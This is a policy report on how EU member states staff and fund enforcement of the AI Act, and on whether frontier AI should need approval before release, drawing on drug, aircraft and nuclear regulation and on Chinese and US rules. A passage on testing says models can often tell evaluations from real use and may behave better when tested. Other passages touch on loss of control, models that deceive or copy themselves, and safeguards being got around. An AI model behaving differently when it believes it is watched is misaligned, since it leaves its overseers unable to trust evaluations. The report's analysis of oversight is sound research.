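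In June, another 12 states had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six had appointed none. Germany has since passed its law, which should bring the total to ten. In September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) listed 72 bodies in 30 countries, three of them outside the EU, and reported that only Bulgaria and Iceland lacked a defined structure. This list is more inclusive than the institute's table. For example, it includes Austria and Belgium, where the institute had found in June that the likely authorities had not yet been appointed.

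The law firm CMS gives a far larger number in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. It counts every existing authority that inspects products, reasoning that each will have to deal with AI inside the products it already covers. Its examples include the Hellenic Recycling Agency in Greece and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Another 208 bodies protect fundamental rights and may request documents.

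The figure of 2,000 is probably too high. CMS's list covers 38 product categories, including tobacco, crystal glass and shoe labelling, whereas the AI Act's annex lists only about 20 product laws. Still, CMS is right that a vendor may face many authorities. The low counts are also compatible with the high one, because Europe has had many product inspectors for decades, but until recently few countries had decided who would inspect hiring tools or credit scores, which belong to no traditional product category.

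The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025, but AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, objected that nobody could enforce them effectively in Germany because the country had not appointed a supervisor to receive complaints. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that appoints nobody, which puts some pressure on governments, but such cases usually take years.

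### Four national designs

| Country | Who inspects AI systems | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 15 existing regulators, with a new national AI Office to coordinate them | Regulators appointed in 2025; the office's board appointed in August 2026 |
| Germany | The Federal Network Agency, unless the law names another authority, such as the financial regulator or a state body | Law published in July 2026 |
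| Italy | The National Cybersecurity Agency, with three financial regulators for their own sector | Law in force since October 2025 |
| Denmark | Three authorities, for the bans only | Law in force since August 2025; a second law still missing a year later |

Ireland's choice is attractive because a medicines regulator already knows hospitals and a central bank already knows lenders. Many of the responsibilities already existed, and Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update* identifies new surveillance duties mainly for high-risk systems in finance and law enforcement. But each of the 15 regulators needs someone who understands AI, and the coordinating office that is supposed to help them was late. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported the appointments on 5 August, three days after the target date for setting up the office. On the same day, Offaly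 Independent's *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) reported that the government had only just approved and published the wider bill on regulating AI.

The German government rejected a single authority for all AI systems, mainly because there was no time to set one up. It also decided against using the data-protection authorities for the most sensitive areas, such as policing and border control, partly because those authorities focus on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation. Instead, the Network Agency, which already supervises telecommunications and energy networks, will have an independent chamber for those areas. The act, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, almost a year after the deadline.

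Italy was quicker and gave the main role to a cybersecurity agency. Its expertise suits the Act's requirement that systems withstand attacks, but the agency will probably have to learn how to judge whether a hiring tool is unfair to older applicants.

Denmark's law covers only the bans, though the country looks like a success in the institute's table because the law took effect on the day of the deadline. The Danish Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) explains the division of work in its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The agency supervises the bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work, among others. The data-protection authority supervises the bans on predicting crimes from personality profiles and on sorting people by biometric data, and the court administration is also responsible for part of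 the supervision.

A bill to cover more of the Act lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026. When the transparency duties began to apply in August, no Danish authority was responsible for them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The employers' federation was also unhappy because companies had nobody to ask for guidance and can't postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year.

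Yet Denmark is also one of the few countries that have carried out inspections. In September, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, including in the telemarketing industry. Denmark's narrow law gave authorities the power to enforce the bans almost a year before Germany published its broader one.

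### Staff and money

The most detailed public figures come from the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill that the German federal government sent to parliament in March. It gives the Network Agency 43 posts for AI, with 33.2 for specialist work and 9.8 for support such as personnel and IT management. In total, the work costs the agency about €13.5 million a year, including €6.3 million for items such as IT systems, a regulatory sandbox and the connection to the EU database.

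Besides market surveillance, the agency has to handle complaints, advise firms and designate certifiers. The table below shows the government's estimate of the working time for market surveillance alone. The last column is based on 1,600 hours per full-time post, which matches the bill's figures for several federal bodies.

| Who | Hours a year | Cost a year | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | 28,480 | €5.8 million | 18 |
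| Financial regulator (BaFin) | 31,333 | €2.1 million | 20 |
| The 16 federal states | 275,360 | €26.1 million | 172 |

More than four-fifths of the hours are in the states. Their inspectors already check machines, toys and other products, and will now have to check the AI inside them too. The financial regulator covers only one sector but plans slightly more hours than the Network Agency. The 18 people at the Network Agency will be responsible for most hiring tools, among many other things.

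These numbers are rough estimates. The government extrapolated the states' total from those that answered its survey, which account for 76.5% of all state surveillance work. It also acknowledged that federal bodies found the estimates difficult because they had done nothing comparable before. Even approved posts may be hard to fill. KI Bundesverband, the German AI industry's association, doubts in its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) that every state data-protection authority will find the staff it needs. The doubt is reasonable, even though the association's members would prefer to deal with one authority rather than 16.

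In its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), the European Commission estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, depending on what structures it already had. The Network Agency's 43 posts alone exceed that range. All the annual working time in the German bill, including cooperation between authorities and the other tasks, adds up to about 327 posts, or 13 times the Commission's upper figure.

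Part of the gap has legitimate explanations. Germany is the largest member state, and its federal structure requires a lot of coordination. The German total also includes time that existing product inspectors will spend on AI, which the Commission may have treated as part of their normal work. Legislators also added duties to the Act after 2021. But governments had the Commission's figure when they negotiated the law, and an estimate of 1 to 25 staff would have given finance ministers little reason to budget for hundreds.

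Article 70 of the Act requires every state to report to the Commission every two years on its authorities' funding and staff, which should allow better comparisons between countries.

### How many systems an authority could examine

The German hours allow a rough estimate of how many high-risk systems the Network Agency could examine in a year once the requirements apply. Nobody knows how many such systems there will be. In 2021 the European Commission expected total compliance costs of €100–500 million, and its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives a cost of €6,000–7,000 per application. Dividing the total by the cost per application implies between 14,000 and 83,000 high-risk systems in the EU. The true number could be lower if the total includes other costs, or higher because AI has spread since then.

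The rest of the calculation depends on three assumptions.

- A third of these systems are on sale in Germany and fall to the Network Agency, which gives about 5,000 to 28,000 systems.
- Half of the agency's 28,480 surveillance hours go into examining systems. The other half goes into support, training, legal disputes and checking whether firms have corrected earlier faults.
- A quick check takes 10 hours, a review 40 hours and a full investigation 200 hours.

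Each row of the table shows what happens if the agency spends all its examination time on one kind of check.

| Kind of check | Checks a year | Share of 5,000 systems | Share of 28,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check: is the system registered and the file complete? | 1,424 | 28% | 5% |
| Review: read the file closely and run a standard test | 356 | 7% | 1.3% |
| Full investigation: design new tests, hear the provider, write a decision | 71 | 1.4% | 0.25% |

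In practice the agency would mix quick checks, reviews and full investigations, and could do 500, 100 and 26 of them respectively with the same hours. Even on the lower estimate of the number of systems, a typical vendor would face a full investigation about once every 190 years.

The hours per check matter most and are the least certain. An inspector who has examined ten hiring tools will need less time for the eleventh. Software can help with reading the files, and the German government wants its authorities to automate their work with AI where that is safe and economical. If software halved the time per review, the agency could do 712 a year, or 14% of 5,000 systems. But an investigation could easily take 1,000 hours if the provider disputes every finding.

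Authorities normally inspect only a small share of products, and nobody expects them to test every toy. But complaints will make up for the lack of inspections less well with hiring tools than with toys.

### Skill and access

Even a well-funded regulator needs time to acquire expertise. The German government expects a shortage of AI specialists and has argued for concentrating work at the Federal Network Agency because separate authorities would compete for the same few people. It also concedes that the agency's current officials often know AI broadly but lack specialised knowledge, and that even the planned competence centre will need outside experts at first. Those experts may also work for the companies the agency inspects, so the agency will need the same conflict-of-interest rules as a notified body.

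Some authorities have more relevant expertise than others. Kilian (2026) pointed out to the German parliament that the financial regulator already has experience with checking AI components in banks' credit-risk models. It will have to adapt this practice to the AI Act. Credit-risk models and hiring tools raise similar statistical questions, so the regulator's staff could probably share useful expertise with the Network Agency. A state inspector who has spent 20 years testing lifts has much less relevant experience to draw on when a lift's safety system uses machine learning.

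The law firm CMS doubts that most authorities could make sense of a system's source code, and calls the power to demand it excessive in most cases. CMS advises companies that would rather not hand over their code, but its practical point is sound. However, inspectors will mostly run tests rather than read code, so the authority needs somebody who can design a test and judge whether a difference between two groups could be due to chance. That skill is much more common than the ability to build language models, and universities teach it in ordinary statistics courses.

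Authorities also need technical means of access. The German bill mentions test software, test laboratories and anonymous purchases. Testing a hiring tool that runs on the vendor's servers requires little more than an account and a set of invented CVs. The Network Agency first has to build a secure digital registry for the confidential part of the EU database, which covers areas such as policing.

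A regulator's access can be weakest where the state itself uses the AI. Under the March bill, if the Network Agency suspects that a federal tax or customs authority is breaking the AI Act in tax matters, it may use its powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two fail to agree in time, the case passes to the ministry, which would then supervise the AI of authorities that answer to it. The government justifies special treatment by the need to protect tax secrecy, but it could have done that by restricting who may read the files.

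### The experience with data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the closest precedent for a digital law that national authorities enforce across the EU. When a company processes data in several countries, the authority in the country of its main European base normally leads the case. Marcelin describes this arrangement, called the "one-stop shop", as decentralised enforcement combined with a duty to cooperate.

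Many large American technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so the data-protection authority of a country of about five million people had to lead cases that affected hundreds of millions. Its resources grew, but for years other authorities and campaigners complained that it was too slow. It replied that the cases were complex and that companies had a right to be heard.

The WhatsApp case shows how the delays arose. In December 2018 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into whether the messaging service told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later it sent the other national authorities a draft decision proposing a fine of €30–50 million. Eight of them objected, and the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, settled the dispute in July 2021. The Irish authority issued its final decision that September, with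 a fine of €225 million. The dispute took up about nine of the 33 months, so most of the time passed before the other authorities could object. But their objections made the fine several times larger, which is an argument for letting other authorities intervene.

The EU has since adopted procedural rules, including deadlines, for cross-border data-protection cases. The AI Act avoids the bottleneck by having no lead authority for most systems. If a Dublin vendor sells a faulty hiring tool in Denmark, a Danish authority can investigate without waiting for an Irish one. Under the AI Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office also now supervises many systems from companies that built the underlying model themselves, which relieves Ireland of some of the hardest cases.

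Without a lead authority, several authorities may also investigate the same popular tool while nobody looks at an obscure one. They may interpret "sufficiently representative" data differently, so a vendor could satisfy one country but not its neighbour. The AI Act has a board of national representatives, but according to researchers whom Marcelin cites, it can only advise and coordinate. Authorities can challenge one another's measures, but nobody can easily force an inactive authority to investigate.

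### Ways to stretch scarce capacity

The cheapest remedy is to share what authorities already know. Germany's competence centre will advise all the country's AI authorities, but the bill allows it only 6,400 hours a year, or four posts, which is very little for several hundred inspectors in 16 states. Pooling across borders could achieve more. If all 27 countries together had five times the Network Agency's hours and agreed on who examines what, they could fully investigate 355 different systems a year, or 2.5% of 14,000. That is still a small share, but each result would be useful in every country where the vendor sells the system.

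EU testing facilities would extend the same idea to equipment. Article 84 of the Act requires the Commission to designate at least one, which can test systems and give technical advice when national authorities ask. A single laboratory could write a good set of paired CVs in all the EU's languages for 27 authorities to use. Shared facilities seem the most promising remedy for small countries, which can hardly justify a laboratory of their own. These countries would still need someone who can turn a test result into a decision that would be upheld in court.

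The scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects, can also advise national authorities at their request. Its experts are probably better qualified than anyone a small authority could hire. But they have other jobs, and the panel's main task is to support the AI Office on general-purpose models. Member states may also have to pay for its advice. An authority might reasonably consult it on two or three difficult cases a year but can't rely on it for routine inspections.

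Fees charged to firms would give regulators a steadier income than annual budget negotiations. If 5,000 systems each paid €1,000 a year, the Network Agency would receive €5 million, more than a third of what its AI work costs. The fee per system would be small compared with the €6,000–7,000 that the Commission estimates it costs to make one application compliant. Unlike a notified body's customers, vendors paying a compulsory fee can't switch to a more lenient authority, so the agency would be under much less pressure to approve bad systems. The fee would be a heavier burden for a start-up with one product than for a large vendor, but a lower rate for small firms could solve this. A bigger risk is that the finance ministry cuts the agency's budget by the amount raised in fees.

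Moving cases to Brussels would avoid building the same expertise 27 times and would produce one interpretation of the law. This makes sense for systems whose provider also built the model, because one company holds the evidence. But the AI Office is itself small, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It also has no inspectors who know local hospitals, schools or employers, and national authorities will receive most complaints, in the local language. If Brussels also took over hiring tools, it would need many of the people national authorities are now trying to recruit.

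### Whether a few inspectors can deter

An authority that examines one system in 70 might still have a large effect if the other 69 vendors believe they could be next. A vendor with €3 million in annual sales, for example, could save €50,000 by skipping a proper test for bias. For a small firm, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk requirements is 3% of turnover, which is €90,000 for this vendor. The fine alone would deter it only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 55%, a detection rate no authority can achieve.

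If an order to withdraw the product costs the vendor a year of sales, the total loss is about €3.1 million, and skipping the test stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 1.6%. That is only slightly above the 1.4% in the table for an agency that spends all its time on full investigations of 5,000 systems. This calculation overstates the threat, because an authority would usually let the vendor repair the tool first, and an inspector can miss the fault. However, losing a few large customers after a public finding could hurt the vendor nearly as much as a withdrawal.

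An authority can raise the odds of investigation for the vendors most likely to cut corners. It could start with tools that affect many people, vendors whose files are incomplete, and systems that produce odd results in a cheap standard test. If 300 of the 5,000 systems meet these criteria and the agency spends 40 of its 71 investigations on them, each of the 300 has a 13% chance of being investigated, while each of the others still has a 0.7% chance. This works only if the criteria predict faults reasonably well. Authorities won't know which ones do until they have examined some systems, so their first years should include more random checks than later ones.

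New York's agency could choose its own cases but mostly waited for complaints, and firms soon had little reason to fear enforcement. A European authority with 18 people could do better if it set aside some staff hours each year to check tools that have drawn no complaints, and published its findings.

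## Pre-market approval for frontier AI: the drug, aircraft and nuclear analogies

An order to repair or withdraw a frontier model comes too late if the model has already helped somebody make a biological weapon. Many people have therefore proposed *pre-market approval* for the most capable models, which would require a public authority to authorize each model before a company may release it. They usually cite the regulation of drugs, aircraft or nuclear power as a precedent, but these three regimes work quite differently from one another.

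### Drugs: trials before permission

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died from a liquid medicine that its maker had mixed with a poisonous solvent and never tested for safety. The next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it, but an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval and to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

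The company first tests the drug on cells and animals. It then runs Phase 1 trials to find a safe dose, typically in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 typically 300 to 3,000, usually assigned at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. The company runs and pays for the trials, but FDA staff examine the data and can redo the analysis. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

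The company bears the burden of proof throughout. To refuse approval, the FDA only has to show that the evidence for a drug is insufficient, not that the drug is dangerous.

Drug trials still miss some harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no cases. The painkiller Vioxx had been on sale for five years when its maker withdrew it in 2004 because a later trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Drugs are therefore also monitored after approval.

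### Aircraft: a certified design

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each plane. The maker and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree on which rules apply to the design and how the maker will show compliance with each, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.

Some of these rules set very strict numerical limits. For example, a failure that would destroy the plane should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years, too long to test, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation is invalid if one fault can disable both sensors, or if the plane relies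 on only one.

The FAA lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

### Nuclear plants: permission to operate

A nuclear licence covers building and running a plant, whether or not anybody sells it. Britain introduced licensing after a reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957. The operator has to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It might claim that the core will stay cool if the main pumps stop. That claim depends on narrower ones, for example that the backup pumps start in time and that a flood can't cut their power. Each of these needs supporting tests or calculations.

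The regulator looks for gaps in the safety case and can forbid the operator from taking certain steps, such as loading fuel, until it is satisfied. The safety case also sets operating limits, and the operator has to keep it up to date.

This method works for unusual designs because the law does not need a separate test for each one. But it can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft, which also had a safety case, exploded over Afghanistan and killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

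| | Drugs | Aircraft | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Selling a drug for stated uses | The design, the factory and each plane | Building and running a plant |
| Main evidence | Controlled trials on people | Calculations and tests against detailed rules | A safety case |
| Who checks it | The regulator's scientists | Largely the maker's employees, on the regulator's behalf | The regulator, which challenges the operator's argument |
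| Control afterwards | Monitoring and withdrawal | Compulsory repairs and grounding | Regular inspection and operating limits |

### What the proposals would import

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made a more careful case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that the abilities spread quickly to other developers. They wanted safety standards, some way of securing compliance, and registration and reporting so that governments could anticipate developments. The strongest option they discussed for securing compliance was to require a licence to deploy a model, and perhaps to train one. They also warned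 that licensing could protect large companies from competitors. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which would presumably have been among the first licence holders.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) develops the drug analogy most fully, drawing mainly on how the FDA handles high-risk medical devices, including software. The institute, a British research body, would have AI regulation copy the FDA by placing the burden of proof on developers, giving the regulator direct access to evidence, and repeating checks over the product's life. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) puts more weight on the requirement that a drug work. The FDA can accept a cancer drug with severe side effects because it knows what the patient gains. A general-purpose model has no single stated use, so a regulator would have to decide how much risk is acceptable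 in return for benefits nobody has specified.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments plus a licence that depends on the results. They think a simple version would fit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put probabilities on some of the harms, the harms can spread beyond the user, and many firms share responsibility for the finished system. They think better testing and experience with milder rules could eventually make approval workable.

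AI researchers have taken up the nuclear method too. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, sets out four arguments a developer could make: the model cannot cause a catastrophe; it could, but controls would stop it; it could, but it behaves reliably well; or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops being available as models improve. A regulator would then have to judge arguments about controls and trustworthiness, for which there is much less evidence.

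The argument for approval at the point of release has four premises:

1. The developer can measure a model's dangers before release.
2. The results predict what will happen in use.
3. The regulator is able to refuse.
4. A refusal holds everywhere that matters.

### Whether tests before release are good enough

Some dangers can be measured much as a drug's effects are. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial in which 100 people, half of them biology PhDs and half students, worked on tasks related to making a biological threat. It assigned them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 is an old model by now, so the result is of little interest today, but the design is sound. A regulator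 could demand a larger trial and set a limit on the advantage the model may give. (The participants only answered questions. Whether they could have done the laboratory work is another matter.)

Loss of control is harder, because it has no comparable outcome to count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on a plan for federal rules, objects that the plan depends on things that do not exist yet, including evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and certified assessors.

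A supporter of approval can reply that this ignorance is why the burden of proof should be on the developer, and that if nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, its developer should not release it. That position is consistent, but it turns approval into a ban until the science improves. A regulator unwilling to impose a ban would have to accept weaker evidence, and the public might overestimate what its approval showed. Neither outcome resembles drug approval, where the FDA can usually tell a company which trial would settle the matter.

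Both users and the model itself can undermine the second premise. People find new uses for a model after release, connect it to other software and retrain it. Unlike a drug, a model can also sometimes detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it, so a good result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

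Developers could release models in stages, as drug companies do with trials, first to vetted testers, then to a limited number of customers, then to everyone. At each stage, the regulator would use evidence from real use to decide whether the release could go further. This would help a good deal unless the developer published the weights, which would make the model available to everyone at once.

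### Whether the regulator can refuse: the Boeing 737 MAX

An AI regulator short of experts would probably have to rely on the developer's, and American aviation shows how such an arrangement can fail.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s airliner, in 2017. Its larger engines sat further forward and could push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS acted on data from a single sensor. False readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

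During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to about 2.5, and had extended its use to low speeds. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

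According to the House transportation committee's final report (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to the MCAS software and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act for it knew about the session but didn't tell the agency. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) said Boeing's assumptions took too little account of the many alarms that would be going off in the cockpit. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

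Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process and that delegation was a sound part of it. Both findings can be true, because a firm can follow a process that lets it omit a critical fact. Airliners also became extremely safe during decades of delegated certification, which is some evidence in its favor.

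The FAA itself made its worst decision, which was to let the planes keep flying after the first crash while Boeing worked on the software. The agency's own analysis after that crash suggested that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The second crash came within five months of the first. The FAA clearly had the power to ground the planes, but it was unwilling to use that power against an important manufacturer on uncertain evidence.

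The 737 MAX case is a strong argument against delegation that lets a company choose what the regulator learns. In 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. An AI law could copy both rules. It should also cover late changes, because giving a model new tools after its evaluation resembles Boeing's late changes to MCAS.

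Regulators can also be too strict. In 2012 the US nuclear regulator approved two reactors in Georgia, its first approval of new construction since 1978. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but critics also blame the licensing process. Refusing a drug or reactor creates few visible victims, so a regulator that fears scandal has a reason to refuse too often. An AI regulator would have the same reason, but it would also face pressure to approve systems from a government worried about falling behind other countries.

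### Whether a refusal holds

If the FDA refuses a drug and another country approves it, the drug mainly endangers patients in that other country. An AI model that one government has refused can still do harm in that government's own country, because people can run it on a server abroad or download it. Carpenter and Ezell's point about harms that spread therefore also limits how much harm a refusal can prevent.

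Aviation is a somewhat encouraging precedent for frontier AI. Few companies make large airliners, they want to sell them everywhere, and for decades other authorities largely relied on the FAA's certificate. Frontier AI also has few developers, and most of them need the American and European markets. But relying on another country's certificate requires trust, and the governments concerned trust one another much less on AI than on aviation. Even in aviation, that trust has limits. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, and European authorities did their own review before letting it fly again.

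Refusing to approve a model can be useful even if the refusal lasts only until a competitor catches up. If the model is unusually good at finding security holes, a three-month delay gives software companies time to repair some of them. Buying time in this way is a weaker aim than the FDA's but a more realistic one.

A release gate also does nothing about accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The nuclear analogy is better than the other two here, because an operator needs permission to start the reactor. A comparable AI law would require permission for large training runs or for internal use of a very capable model. It would address the danger earlier, but regulators would have to decide with the least evidence, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

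### China's check before release

Since August 2023, China has required companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file the services with the Cyberspace Administration of China before opening them to the public. In practice, this filing works more like a licence than a formality, because the authorities examine the documents, test the service and can hold it back.

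The national cybersecurity standards committee specified the tests in a 2024 document, TC260-003, which lists 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

| What is under test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
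| Answers to questions covering the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The European drafts on AI lack pass marks like these. The last row is sensible, because without it a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. But a service can still pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be absurd for instructions on making nerve gas.

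The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the number has kept growing. Applications that only call a model already on file go through a simpler local registration. The administration lists the services that passed but not those that failed, so outsiders can't work out how often it refuses.

The check doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. Because it applies to services, it doesn't directly control weights that people outside China download. TC260-003 urges developers to be careful with models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but sets no test for these risks.

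China's experience is decent evidence that a state can check hundreds of services before release without stopping its industry. It is much weaker evidence about whether a regulator could recognise a catastrophic model, because the Chinese authorities mostly look for content they can identify by reading it.

### Where American law stands

No American law requires federal approval before a company releases a frontier model. The three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. According to the California State Assembly's summary, the bill would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier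 Models.

In *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, Mills (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation between developers and agencies and ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic the same month that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. If so, the government has already required permission for particular models, under a law meant to control exports.

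Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to share new models with the federal government before releasing them (Grube, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, 2026). Companies would also have to test the models for safety and security (Belmore, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, 2026). Schatz promises "enforceable safety and security standards" in his announcement, which Targeted News Service carried. The bill would create an approval system only if companies had to wait for the board's decision and the board could refuse a release.

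That distinction matters for Warner's earlier bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, which he introduced in July. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes it as mandatory government testing. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* summarizes the bill as requiring developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. This would give the agency notice and a chance to warn others, but developers wouldn't need its approval to release the model. Three weeks is also short compared with the ten months the FDA usually takes to review a new drug.

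The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, has a similar gap. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless its developer took part in an Energy Department evaluation programme. Deployment includes publishing the weights, so an open release would not avoid the requirement. But the bill requires only participation, so a developer that cooperated fully and did badly could apparently still release the model.

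| Bill | Before release | Power or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Take part in a federal evaluation | $1 million a day for violations |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | Hand over the weights 21 days ahead | At least $100,000 a day while the model stays available |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Publish transparency reports; large developers also a safety framework, with annual audits | Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency |
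| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Build in the ability to shut the system down | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |

The daily fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so even a fine of $1 million a day is less than 4% of its revenue. A company that expects to lose its lead by waiting may treat the fine as a cost of release.

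The last two bills in the table rely on emergency intervention instead of pre-market approval. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes one of them. The other, the House's FRONTIER Act, has a more detailed procedure, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets out. Under that act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless renewed.

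Because the brake covers development and internal use, it applies earlier than drug approval does. But it reverses the burden of proof, so the government would have to show that the danger is imminent, probably with evidence that only the developer has. Audits would supply some of that evidence, though *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that they are annual and apply only to developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The FAA still waited to act after the Lion Air crash, even though it had a similar power, much better data and an actual accident as evidence.

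Senate negotiators have considered a middle course. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that the commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have to produce the evidence, as in a safety case, but would not have to wait for permission each time. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the same draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

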